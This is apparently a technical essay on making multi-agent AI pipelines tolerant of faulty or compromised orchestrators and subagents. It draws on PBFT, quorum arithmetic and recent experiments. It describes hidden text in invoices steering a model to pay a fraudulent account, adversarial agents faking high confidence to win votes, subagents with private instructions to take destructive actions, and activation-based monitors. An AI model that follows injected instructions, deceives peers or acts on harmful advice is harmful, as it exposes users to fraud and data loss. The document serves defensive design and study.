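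### Why subagents cannot vote out their orchestrator

PBFT, HotStuff and Aegean all assume a fixed list of members who can reach one another. A group that needs three votes out of four has to know who the four are. In many AI pipelines, however, the orchestrator creates the subagents and can create more. If A, B and C could replace it by majority vote, it could start four new subagents and instruct them to vote for it.

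The subagents also need to exchange their suspicions. If every message goes through the orchestrator, one subagent's suspicion reaches another only if the orchestrator passes it on.

Even with a fixed membership and direct messages, A, B and C would make poor successors. PBFT replicas all hold the same state and run the same program, so any of them can lead. A has read the invoices and B has looked up the accounts, but possibly neither has seen the user's request. C has the payment tool, so making it the orchestrator would let one agent both choose the payments and make them.

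Subagents also have no authority to appoint a replacement. PBFT fixes the order of succession in advance, whereas a subagent takes its instructions from the orchestrator it would be replacing. A developer could grant subagents this authority, but text hidden in an invoice could then persuade them to replace an honest orchestrator. Warning subagents about compromised orchestrators might also make them suspicious of honest ones.

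### Reporting to the user or operator

The nearest equivalent of a view change is for a subagent to hold off on the doubtful action and report it to the user or the operator who runs the product, since they have authority over the orchestrator. The subagent's report corresponds to a backup's announcement, and the human decides whether to start a new orchestrator.

The report should contain evidence, as PBFT's announcements do. C could send the order exactly as received, the conflicting supplier record, and a note of whether it has paid anything. A bare statement that the orchestrator seems suspicious would give the user little to act on. The user can judge whether they wanted the payment, while the operator is better placed to read the logs and trace where account X came from.

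The report has to bypass the orchestrator, for instance through a notice that the payment tool sends whenever C holds a payment. Without such a channel, C can only decline to pay, and the user might not find out until the supplier complains.

PBFT waits for f + 1 suspicions because a single replica may be lying or have a bad connection. If the user can check the evidence directly, one report from C should be enough to act on. But a report should only pause the payment, not remove the orchestrator, since a pause is easy to reverse.

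Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the payment is wrong, given C's evidence, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of delaying a good payment. Pausing is better on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × c

If a delay costs 10, C should hold the payment of 40,000 when the chance that it is wrong is above about 1 in 4,000. For a payment of 100, the chance would have to be above 1 in 11.

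Replacing the orchestrator needs a separate calculation, because C has already protected the 40,000 by holding it. If the remaining payments total 5,000 and starting again would cost 500, replacement is worthwhile when the orchestrator has more than a 1 in 10 chance of diverting them all. The user may also want to replace an orchestrator that has made an honest mistake and is likely to make more.

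These sums cover only accidental false alarms. A compromised B could raise them deliberately, to delay the work or to make the user less attentive. Someone who has dismissed nine false reports will probably read the tenth less carefully, which gives an attacker much the same advantage as PBFT's lengthened timeouts. Reports that a program can check before the user sees them, such as a mismatch between two account numbers, are therefore more useful than a subagent's vague report that something seems wrong.

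### What the next orchestrator needs

A new orchestrator that knows nothing about the old one's work may pay invoices twice. One that inherits all of its notes may inherit the mistake as well. PBFT's rule is to keep whatever comes with proof and replace everything else with an empty request. Applied to the invoices, this means that the new orchestrator should receive:

- the user's original request, and the list of invoices if the user approved one
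- a record of completed payments from the bank or the payment tool, with each payment's unique number
- any payment whose outcome is unknown, so that someone can check with the bank before trying again
- the payments on hold, with the evidence against them.

The new orchestrator should not receive the old one's plan, summaries or unfinished orders as established facts. A note such as "B has confirmed account X" would carry the fraud into the new view. If the claim is true, B can confirm the account again.

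The old orchestrator also has to lose its access. PBFT replicas that have entered a new view reject proposals from the previous leader, because each proposal carries its view number. Payment orders could carry a similar number, and the payment tool could refuse any order with an old one. Otherwise, an orchestrator that was only slow might resume and pay invoices its successor had already paid.

The replacement orchestrator may also be faulty. PBFT's limit of f faulty leaders in a row holds only if no more than f replicas are faulty, and Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently. To make this assumption more realistic when attackers are involved, they recommend giving replicas different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators. A new orchestrator usually runs the same model with the same prompt as the old one, so if text hidden in an invoice misled the first,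 it will probably mislead the second too.

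## How many redundant agents are needed, and when voting fails

Neither replacing an orchestrator nor running more agents in parallel helps much if the new agents share the old orchestrator's weakness. The classical theorems give the number of copies needed, but that number is enough only if the copies fail independently.

### What f + 1, 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 copies provide

If at most f copies are faulty, any f + 1 copies include at least one honest one. A system that acts only when all f + 1 agree will never act on a false result, because the honest copy will disagree with it. However, a single faulty copy can stop the work, which is acceptable where stopping is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems, each built from two separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the slat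 and flap control disconnected if the programs' outputs differed too much, and the crew could still fly safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

With 2f + 1 copies, the honest ones form a majority and the work can continue. But something trustworthy has to give every copy the same input and count the results.

A group with no such trusted component has to reach agreement through its own messages, some of which may be very late. Castro and Liskov explain why this takes 3f + 1. A group of n cannot wait for more than n − f responses, because the f faulty members may never answer. But the silent members might be honest and slow, in which case f of the responses come from faulty members. The honest responses outnumber the faulty ones only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f. (Unsigned messages lead to the same number for a different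 reason, and trusted counters can lower it to 2f + 1.)

| Copies | To survive one fault | What the group can do | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| f + 1 | 2 | Stop when any copy disagrees | A trusted comparison and a safe way to stop |
| 2f + 1 | 3 | Outvote the faulty copies and continue | A trusted program that distributes the input and counts the votes |
| 3f + 1 | 4 | Agree without any trusted component | Messages that eventually arrive |

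For the invoices, the cheapest version is two separate lookups of each account number, with the user settling any difference.

### Why quorums have to overlap

A quorum, q, is the number of matching votes required before the group acts. Two quorums contain 2q votes between them, but there are only n voters, so at least 2q − n of them must have voted in both. An honest agent never votes for two conflicting decisions. Both decisions can therefore pass only if everyone in the overlap is faulty, which is impossible if:

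2q − n > f

The quorum must also be small enough to reach when the faulty agents do not vote, so q ≤ n − f. With four agents and one fault, only q = 3 meets both conditions. Any two groups of three then share at least two agents, at least one of which is honest. If q were 2, one pair could decide to pay account X while the other decided to pay account Y.

Adding agents without raising the quorum can remove this protection. If the group of four grows to six and still needs only three votes, two separate groups of three can make conflicting decisions.

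f is also only a designer's estimate. Frank and colleagues calculated how often PBFT would fail if each replica independently had a 1% chance of being faulty. With four replicas and a quorum of three, the group loses its safety guarantee about once in 1,700 cases. With five replicas and a quorum of four, this falls to about once in 100,000. Seven replicas with a quorum of five are less safe than five, at about three in 100,000, even though in the classical model seven replicas tolerate two faults and five tolerate only one. The larger quorum makes the group of five safer but reduces its liveness, since it gets stuck about once in 1,000 cases.

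These figures assume independent failures. Frank and colleagues point out that real failures tend to cluster, for example around a software update or a newly discovered vulnerability.

### Matching answers and separate mistakes

Castro and Liskov require replicas to be deterministic and to start in the same state. Honest replicas that receive the same requests in the same order therefore produce the same results, so their votes match.

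Language models may split the vote by wording the same answer differently, so votes need fixed fields like those in the payment statements that B and C compare. He and Yu describe a more dangerous mismatch, in which two agents approve identical text but interpret a wildcard in it differently. The system then counts two votes for one permission, although the agents approved different things.

*Byzantine Coordinator Voting*, an unsigned Delegation Risk Framework guide to running several AI coordinators, suggests making agents choose from a fixed list of options. This approach suits payments better than research reports.

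A developer can make a model's output more repeatable by having it always pick the most likely next word. But identical copies will then repeat each other's mistakes. Voting needs copies that give the same correct answers but make different mistakes.

To make failures more independent, Castro and Liskov suggest N-version programming for some services. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

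### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had corrected using lessons from an earlier experiment, and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another.

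Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

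About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so one university's teaching does not explain them. Experience did not prevent shared faults either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

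Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than the independence calculation predicts. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. One of their explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

### The same test with AI coding agents

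Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running a total of 23 models, and asked each model for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

On one million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be a different circle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in several companies' tools. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs had failures, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

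Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, roughly as often as a typical faulty program alone, because two of their members shared a mistake.

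### Shared errors when models answer questions

Subagents also answer questions that have no test suite, such as whether an invoice looks genuine. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Five open models each answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The paper compared five ways of combining the votes, including a simple majority and weighting by confidence. None was consistently more accurate than asking one model once.

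Most of these questions had only two possible answers, so any two wrong answers had to match. The mathematics results are better evidence of shared errors. When several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The models also agreed more often than chance when asked to choose A, B, C or D after a string of random characters, even though no choice was correct. Today's best models are much stronger than these five, but their errors may not be more varied. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable.

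*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more encouraging results. One model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and a jury of different models helped select one. On every benchmark that was not already nearly solved, the jury method beat every other method that did not have access to the correct answers. On one benchmark, the jury method got 56.7% of problems right, compared with 36.7% for taking the solution-writing model's most common answer. The jury improved accuracy because the models made different errors, but the errors they all shared limited the improvement.

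These findings are compatible. A difficult calculation has many possible wrong answers, so different models are less likely to settle on the same one, and their agreement is useful evidence. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models decide whether to pay an invoice, because there are only two possible answers and a good forgery pushes every model toward the wrong one.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how much shared errors limit a very large group. In their mathematical model, whether an agent gets a question wrong depends partly on a difficulty that all agents share and partly on its own luck. Each agent is right with probability α, and ρ measures how much of the difficulty is shared, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Even with an unlimited number of agents and the best possible way of combining their answers, the chance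 of a wrong result is:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ÷ √ρ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If each agent is right 90% of the time, the error rate's lower limit is 0.5% when ρ is 0.25, 3.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 7.6% when ρ is 0.8. Adding agents cannot push the error rate below these limits, but choosing agents whose errors are less correlated can. On three datasets, Turkmen and colleagues got better results by choosing models based on how much new information each added than by choosing the most accurate ones.

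Disagreement is still useful. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) suggests treating it as a sign that a question needs evidence, a tool or a person. The Gothenburg signals worked this way, running two programs and defaulting to a safe response when their outputs differed.

### The Honest Quorum Problem

He and Yu say a validator has an "epistemic fault" when it follows the voting rules but endorses a wrong action or fails to endorse a right one. The AI validators in their earlier example, which approved a change that broke a security boundary, had this fault. In the Honest Quorum Problem, enough validators with this fault endorse the same wrong action to approve it. "Honest" means only that they obeyed the protocol.

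Validators' mistakes threaten safety when they converge on one wrong action, and liveness when they scatter, with some validators abstaining and others rejecting a good action.

He and Yu prove that votes alone cannot establish that an action is correct. Suppose a rule approves payments based only on who voted and how. To be useful, it must approve at least one pattern of votes. That same pattern could occur when the account belongs to the supplier, or when it belongs to a fraudster and the validators are all mistaken. Like the lieutenants who could not identify the traitor, the rule has the same information in both situations, so it approves both payments.

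A higher threshold does not help, because the validators could all be mistaken and vote unanimously. The proof assumes no limit on how many can make the same mistake. He and Yu conclude that a guarantee requires at least one of the following:

- a fixed test that always gives the right answer
- a trusted verifier
- evidence that independently shows the action is correct
- a limit on how many validators will endorse the same wrong action.

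A second result concerns copies of one model. Let C be an event that makes every copy endorse the same wrong action, such as an invoice with hidden text that fools the model. If the copies have enough votes for a quorum, then:

P(the group approves a wrong action) ≥ P(C)

This follows because the group approves a wrong action whenever C happens. If one invoice in 500 contains such text, a quorum of copies approves a wrong payment at least once in every 500 invoices on average. Adding ten copies does not lower that minimum, because it does not change how many invoices contain the text.

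### Choosing a quorum when honest agents make mistakes

The last item on He and Yu's list, a limit on shared mistakes, still allows a guarantee based on counting. Let e be the largest number of honest validators that will endorse a wrong action. Let u be the largest number of honest validators whose votes for a right action are unusable, because they reject it, abstain, time out or answer in a form that does not match the others. The quorum q has to meet three conditions:

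- **q > f + e.** A wrong action can get f votes from Byzantine validators and e from mistaken ones, so the quorum must be larger than the two combined.
- **2q − n > f.** This is the overlap condition, and e does not appear in it because a mistaken but honest validator still votes only once.
- **q ≤ n − f − u.** A right action must be able to pass even if all f Byzantine validators withhold their votes and u honest votes are unusable.

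| n | f | e | u | To block wrong actions | To prevent conflicting decisions | To approve right actions | Quorum that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | q ≥ 4 | q ≥ 5 | q ≤ 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 | q ≥ 6 | q ≥ 5 | q ≤ 5 | None |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | q ≥ 2 | q ≥ 3 | q ≤ 2 | None |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | q ≥ 4 | q ≥ 4 | q ≤ 4 | 4 |

The first two rows differ only in e. When four honest validators may make the same mistake, a wrong action can get five votes, so the quorum has to be at least six. But only five usable votes are guaranteed for a right action.

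The third row shows the classical minimum of four agents for one Byzantine fault. This group fails even though no honest validator endorses a wrong action. One Byzantine validator and one unusable vote leave only two votes, which are not enough to prevent conflicting decisions. PBFT avoids this because its honest replicas all eventually give the same correct result. To tolerate both the Byzantine validator and the unusable vote, the group needs at least six validators.

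In general, a suitable quorum exists only if both of these are true:

n > 2f + e + u

n > 3f + 2u

More validators help if e and u grow more slowly than n. This may not happen with copies of the same model, because they may all misjudge the same invoice, in which case each new copy adds one to e as well as to n. In He and Yu's example, seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2. Blocking wrong actions would require a quorum of all seven votes, but only four are certain to be available for right ones. Seven validators from three model families have the values in the first row of the table and can use a quorum of five. He and Yu made up these figures to illustrate the calculation, so they are not evidence that mixing model families reduces e to two.

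### Measuring e and u

He and Yu describe how to measure e and u but report no measured values. A developer would first define the kind of decision, such as approving supplier payments, and have the validators vote on examples whose correct answers are known. For each bad payment, the developer would count the false endorsements, then set e high enough to cover nearly all the cases, with a margin for sampling error. The developer would set u the same way, using the unusable votes on good payments.

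In He and Yu's illustration, "nearly all" means 95%, so 5% of bad actions can get more than e false endorsements. That is far too many for payments of 40,000, but a stricter limit requires much more data. To be 95% confident that fewer than one bad payment in 1,000 gets more than e false endorsements, the developer would need to test about 3,000 bad payments without finding one that does. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures when the required reliability is extremely high.

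He and Yu count how many validators fail at once, because measuring how often pairs make the same mistake does not show how often all of them fail together. Suppose three validators are each wrong half of the time, and any two of them err independently. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never.

An attacker can also choose which cases to send. If e is two for ordinary invoices but six for invoices with a certain hidden instruction, the attacker will send the second kind. The researchers He and Yu recommend including such attacks in the tests, along with corrupted records that several validators share. They also recommend repeating the measurements about every 30 days and whenever a model or tool changes.

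The value of u could be large for anything that requires judgement. Lenz Research, part of a fact-checking company, asked five frontier models to rate 997 claims on a five-point scale from true to false, and the models did not reach consensus on 63% of them. Yes-or-no decisions about payments should produce fewer splits, but a developer would need to check this.

### Where to put the extra agents

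Ten copies of C are no better than one if the compromised orchestrator's order is their only evidence about the account. Ten different models might catch an odd phrase in the order, but none would know which account is on file. He and Yu likewise warn that shared evidence can matter more than differences between models.

The extra agents therefore need to be placed where they can use a source of information that the suspected agent does not control. The main options are:

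| What the developer adds | Extra cost | Faults covered | Faults missed | New single point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more copies of B | Two more lookups per supplier | One faulty B | A lying orchestrator, or a false supplier record | The program that combines the three reports |
| Two more orchestrators | Two more rounds of planning | One mistaken or compromised orchestrator | An invoice that fools all three | The program that sends out the request and counts the votes |
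| A separate checker | One lookup per payment, and possibly a model call | An account that differs from the one on file | A false supplier record | The checker, which can block every payment |

With three copies of subagent B, two can outvote one that misreads a record. This is useful when the subagent's work is difficult and the orchestrator is reliable. But if the copies report to the orchestrator, a compromised orchestrator can ignore them. Copies of C would have to vote before any payment, and a single payment tool would act on the result, so that they don't pay the invoice three times.

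**Using more orchestrators** is the closest equivalent to classical replication. Three orchestrators plan the payments separately, much as DecentLLMs could, but ordinary code pays only the lines that appear on at least two of the three lists. Each orchestrator needs the user's original request, because if they all worked from one orchestrator's summary, they would repeat any mistake in that summary. Likewise, if every orchestrator relies on one copy of A to read the invoices, a mistake by A reaches all three lists.

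The lists also have to be comparable. One orchestrator might combine two invoices from the same supplier into a single transfer while the others pay them separately, which would split the vote over a correct payment. A fixed format with one line per invoice would prevent this. For open-ended research, two good orchestrators might produce different plans even with a fixed format.

The cost of redundancy depends on how much of the pipeline the developer copies. *Byzantine Coordinator Voting* says that four complete coordinators need four times as many model calls as one, and recommends a single coordinator for low-stakes tasks. Copying only the planning should cost less. Two orchestrators are enough to detect one fault if the user can settle disagreements. Using models from different companies should reduce shared mistakes somewhat, though the experiments with coding agents suggest it will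 not remove all of them.

**A separate checker** compares each payment with the user's request and with the supplier records, which it reads directly. It does not need to plan the job or read the invoice text, so hidden text that misleads the orchestrator never reaches it. Ordinary code can check the account numbers.

This option addresses the weakness that He and Yu identify because it adds evidence to the decision. *One Axis No Brake* also supports it. In its multiple-choice experiments, when most agents started with the wrong answer, adding agents, using more varied models or including a stronger member did not correct the error. Giving the agents more information before they revised their answers helped.

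The checker should be able to stop a payment but not start one. A bad payment then goes through only if both the orchestrator and the checker fail. Suppose the orchestrator proposes a bad payment once in 1,000 invoices, and the checker independently misses one bad payment in 20. About one invoice in 20,000 then leads to a loss. But if the supplier records contain a fraudulent account for one invoice in 5,000, and this misleads both agents, the total rises to about one in 4,000. Protecting the supplier records would then do more good than improving the checker further.

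For the invoice pipeline, the checker should come first, because it takes few resources and catches the false report that copies of C cannot detect. For large payments, a second orchestrator should come next, since it could also detect a missing invoice, which never reaches a payment checker. For open-ended research, a second orchestrator may be more useful than a checker, because there is often no record to check against.

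### Who counts the votes

In PBFT, every replica counts votes for itself and the client counts the replies, so no single participant other than the client can falsify the result. An AI pipeline usually has one component that acts on the vote, such as the payment tool. If this component is faulty, it can ignore the result no matter how many agents voted.

A trusted counter reduces the number of agents required. In the third row of the quorum table, four validators could not use a quorum of two because conflicting decisions might both pass. A payment tool that pays each numbered invoice only once would reject the second decision, so quorums would no longer need to overlap. Two votes would then be enough, as long as no honest validator endorsed a wrong payment.

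Ordinary code should count the votes, because hidden text in an invoice might cause a language model to miscount. As in a vote to replace the orchestrator, the developer has to fix the list of voters in advance. The code also needs a way to verify who cast each vote.

Several copies of the counter would not remove the problem, because something still has to combine their results and send the money. The bank could take on part of this role by requiring separate approval from the payment tool and the user for any payment above 25,000. A faulty tool could not then send the 40,000 by itself.

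## Experiments with faulty agents in groups of language models

Researchers have been testing groups of language models with faulty members since at least 2024. Most of these experiments make a peer or a subagent faulty and have either an honest coordinator or none. They are therefore better evidence about compromised peers and subagents than about compromised coordinators.

### Agreeing on a number

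In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave language models a task close to the classical one. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all the others a proposed number with a short justification, reads their proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. The agents have no reason to prefer one number over another.

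The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In 600 games without traitors, they succeeded only 41.6% of the time. Agents succeeded in 67.4% of games with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games, compared with 33.3% for groups of 16. A few lines of ordinary code would succeed in every such game by having each agent adopt the smallest number proposed in the first round.

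Warning the agents about traitors made them worse at agreeing. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of games when its prompt mentioned that some agents might be malicious, although none were. When the prompt instead said that everyone in the group was honest, it succeeded in 75.4% and agreed about twice as fast. This difference probably overstates the harm of a warning, because the second prompt gave the agents an assurance that a developer usually cannot give. Still, the result gives some support to the worry that warning subagents about compromised orchestrators would make them distrust honest ones.

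Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four traitors to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The traitors could propose any number and invent reasons for it, but they could not equivocate, because each message went to everyone. Even one traitor made agreement much rarer. The traitors damaged liveness much more than safety, since most failures were games that ran out of time and the groups seldom settled on a wrong number.

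The groups stalled partly because the traitors' prompt told them that they would win if the deadline passed without agreement. An attacker who wanted the group to choose a particular number, such as 37, might behave differently. The honest agents' instructions may also have contributed to the stalls. One line required all agents to propose the same number, which a single traitor can prevent forever, while another required this only of the honest agents.

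Berdoz and colleagues tested one traitor strategy, with 25 games per setting. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) uses a similar number game with a more capable attacker, trained by reinforcement learning using a model of how the honest agents respond. In both experiments, the attackers are peers of the agents they mislead.

### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the classical one-third bound, which allows at most two malicious agents in a group of seven. Groups of seven agents answered school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K test. With six of the seven malicious, the groups still got between 70% and 90% of the problems right, depending on which agents could talk to each other.

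The malicious agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, while the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat stronger model. All the agents had the same prompt, which asked them to be helpful and solve the problem step by step, so the malicious ones were not trying to deceive anyone. Zheng and colleagues used only ten problems, which they had picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones tended to get them wrong.

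Even on these problems, the weak agents were often right. Before any discussion, the seven agents' average accuracy was at least 62.9% in every network. Even if the honest agent never made a mistake, the other six must have been right more than half of the time. It is not surprising that a group can find the correct answer when most of the weak agents standing in for traitors are giving it.

The groups did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. The weak agents made many more mistakes on this test, and the groups' accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the network.

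### Why the one-third bound still holds

The bound limits what an algorithm can guarantee when messages are unsigned and traitors may do anything. A group that withstands six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo has been shown to withstand only one fairly mild kind of behaviour.

The arithmetic problems also differ from a general's order in a more basic way, because an agent can solve them alone. If the honest agent ignores the other six, it will be right as often as it would be by itself, and adding more malicious agents would not change that. A lieutenant cannot work out by reasoning whether the commander said "attack" or "retreat". Similarly, C cannot work out the account number by reasoning, although it can check whether the lines of an invoice add up to 40,000.

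The comparison group in the same experiment, "traditional" agents with fixed answers, also tolerated more than one-third malicious agents. It withstood three out of seven when every agent could communicate with every other. Four honest agents outvote three malicious ones as long as no agent sends different messages to different agents. Under that condition, tolerating f malicious agents requires 2f + 1 agents in total, which does not conflict with the 3f + 1 bound.

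The experiment suggests that agents can resist a wrong majority if they can check the answer themselves. This helps with the parts of a job that have checkable answers.

### Voting by confidence

Zheng and colleagues built a voting method on this idea. Each agent gives an answer and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1. An agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average score, and counts supporters only to break a tie. One agent with a high score can therefore beat six with lower scores.

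The simpler way to get the score is to ask the agent how confident it is. The other is to use a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes and predicts whether its answer is correct. In a test of the classifier, the one honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the six malicious ones on the older Llama 3 8B. Only the honest agent was right at the start, and the groups chose its answer on all ten problems in every network. When agents reported their own confidence, the groups never got more than 40% of the XSTest questions right.

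A real traitor would simply claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, make this objection and propose a method called self-anchored consensus, in which nobody reports their own confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and uses its own model to score that answer from 0 to 1.
2. The agents send their answers to their neighbours. Each recipient scores the answers it receives.
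3. Each agent looks at the answers that scored lower than its own. It discards the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F. (F is the largest number of bad neighbours that the method is meant to survive.)
4. The agent reads the remaining answers, along with the scores it gave them, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose F is 1 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. It discards only the answer that scored 0.3. If a traitor's wrong answer is persuasive enough to score 0.95, the agent keeps it.

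The method has guarantees if no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbours and the network has enough connections. Specifically, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Each reliable agent then always has at least one neighbour's answer left after filtering, and every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The filtering also cannot split the agents into groups that are cut off from each other.

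The agent assigns all of those scores itself, so the guarantee is only as reliable as its judgement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong. A model has almost nothing to base a score on when the answer is a bank account number, so X could easily score as well as Y.

They compared the two methods in groups of seven. Each group had four strong honest agents. In the first three tests in the table, the other three were two weaker honest agents and one adversary that gave a weak model's answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0. In the last test, all three were adversaries. The figures are the strong agents' accuracy before and after discussion, when every agent could talk to every other:

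| Test | Strong model | Confidence voting | Self-anchored consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The last row is the most informative because GPT-5.6-sol is far more capable than the other models. Its ability did not help under confidence voting, since the rule makes an agent adopt whichever answer is reported with the most confidence.

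Self-anchored consensus did much better, but the strong agents still lost a little accuracy in every row. Four copies of GPT-5.6-sol would have solved every problem without discussion. Weak agents have more to gain from discussion, and their accuracy on the first test rose from 26% to 34%. The method also requires many model calls. With seven agents and the six rounds used in these experiments, one question takes 91 calls.

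Lee and colleagues criticise both leaders and self-reported confidence because an adversary can manipulate them. Like DecentLLMs, their method has no leader, but it does not need every agent to be linked to every other.

Without a leader, someone must still hand out the question. In all these experiments, every honest agent received the true question, but a compromised orchestrator might not provide it.

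### Honest orchestrators that follow a bad subagent

A warning from B protects the user only if somebody acts on it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an honest orchestrator acts on such a warning. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four subagents, one of which has private instructions to pursue a risky goal. In one task, the user asks for more disk space, and an installed cleaning tool would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so any damage must come from a subagent it chose.

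The experiment produced 27,826 valid runs with eight orchestrator models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in three different agent programs. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and program. Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, so this percentage covers a fairly small share of the experiment. The scoring also relied on an AI judge, though it agreed reasonably well with human experts.

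The orchestrator often had good advice but did not follow it. When it had to consult all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer recommendation was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

The timing of the correction made a large difference. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterward. Once a dangerous action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases. Corrections also worked better when they came from a different model family. The orchestrator still preferred the risky advice in 3.3% of tasks after such a correction, compared with 24.0% after one from the same family. This is a reason to mix models beyond reducing correlated errors.

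The orchestrators also relied heavily on each subagent's displayed identity, which could state whether the subagent belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. When these labels were reversed, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%.

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the final harm score in all three agent programs, in one of them from 17.6 to 24.1. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although final harm rose slightly in two programs. Making the orchestrator check before acting helped in two programs but mostly hurt in the third, where few of the subagents' safer responses reached the orchestrator.

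A signature proves who wrote a message, but a language model in the pipeline may take it as a reason to believe the message. Code can verify the signature without showing the model any credentials.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, looked for similar weaknesses in ordinary work. They examined records of 147 runs with no attacker, in which people had already labelled 836 errors. They found that the system had accepted a single result in 78 of the runs without checking it against anything else. They infer that an attacker who controlled one subagent could have controlled the answer.

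The records support a somewhat weaker conclusion. In the example that Bappy and colleagues give, the orchestrator planned four searches, carried out none of them and answered from memory, so no subagent, honest or not, decided the outcome. Some runs also came from a system with only one agent. The records still show that these systems often lacked a second check, which is worrying. All 147 runs had received a perfect security score under the benchmark's own scoring.

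### Detecting corruption from inside the model

A language model's internal activity may show that something is wrong even when its messages look normal. As the model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) average the final layer's activations during normal work and flag an agent whenever its activations differ too much in direction from that average. About 50 normal examples are enough to set this up.

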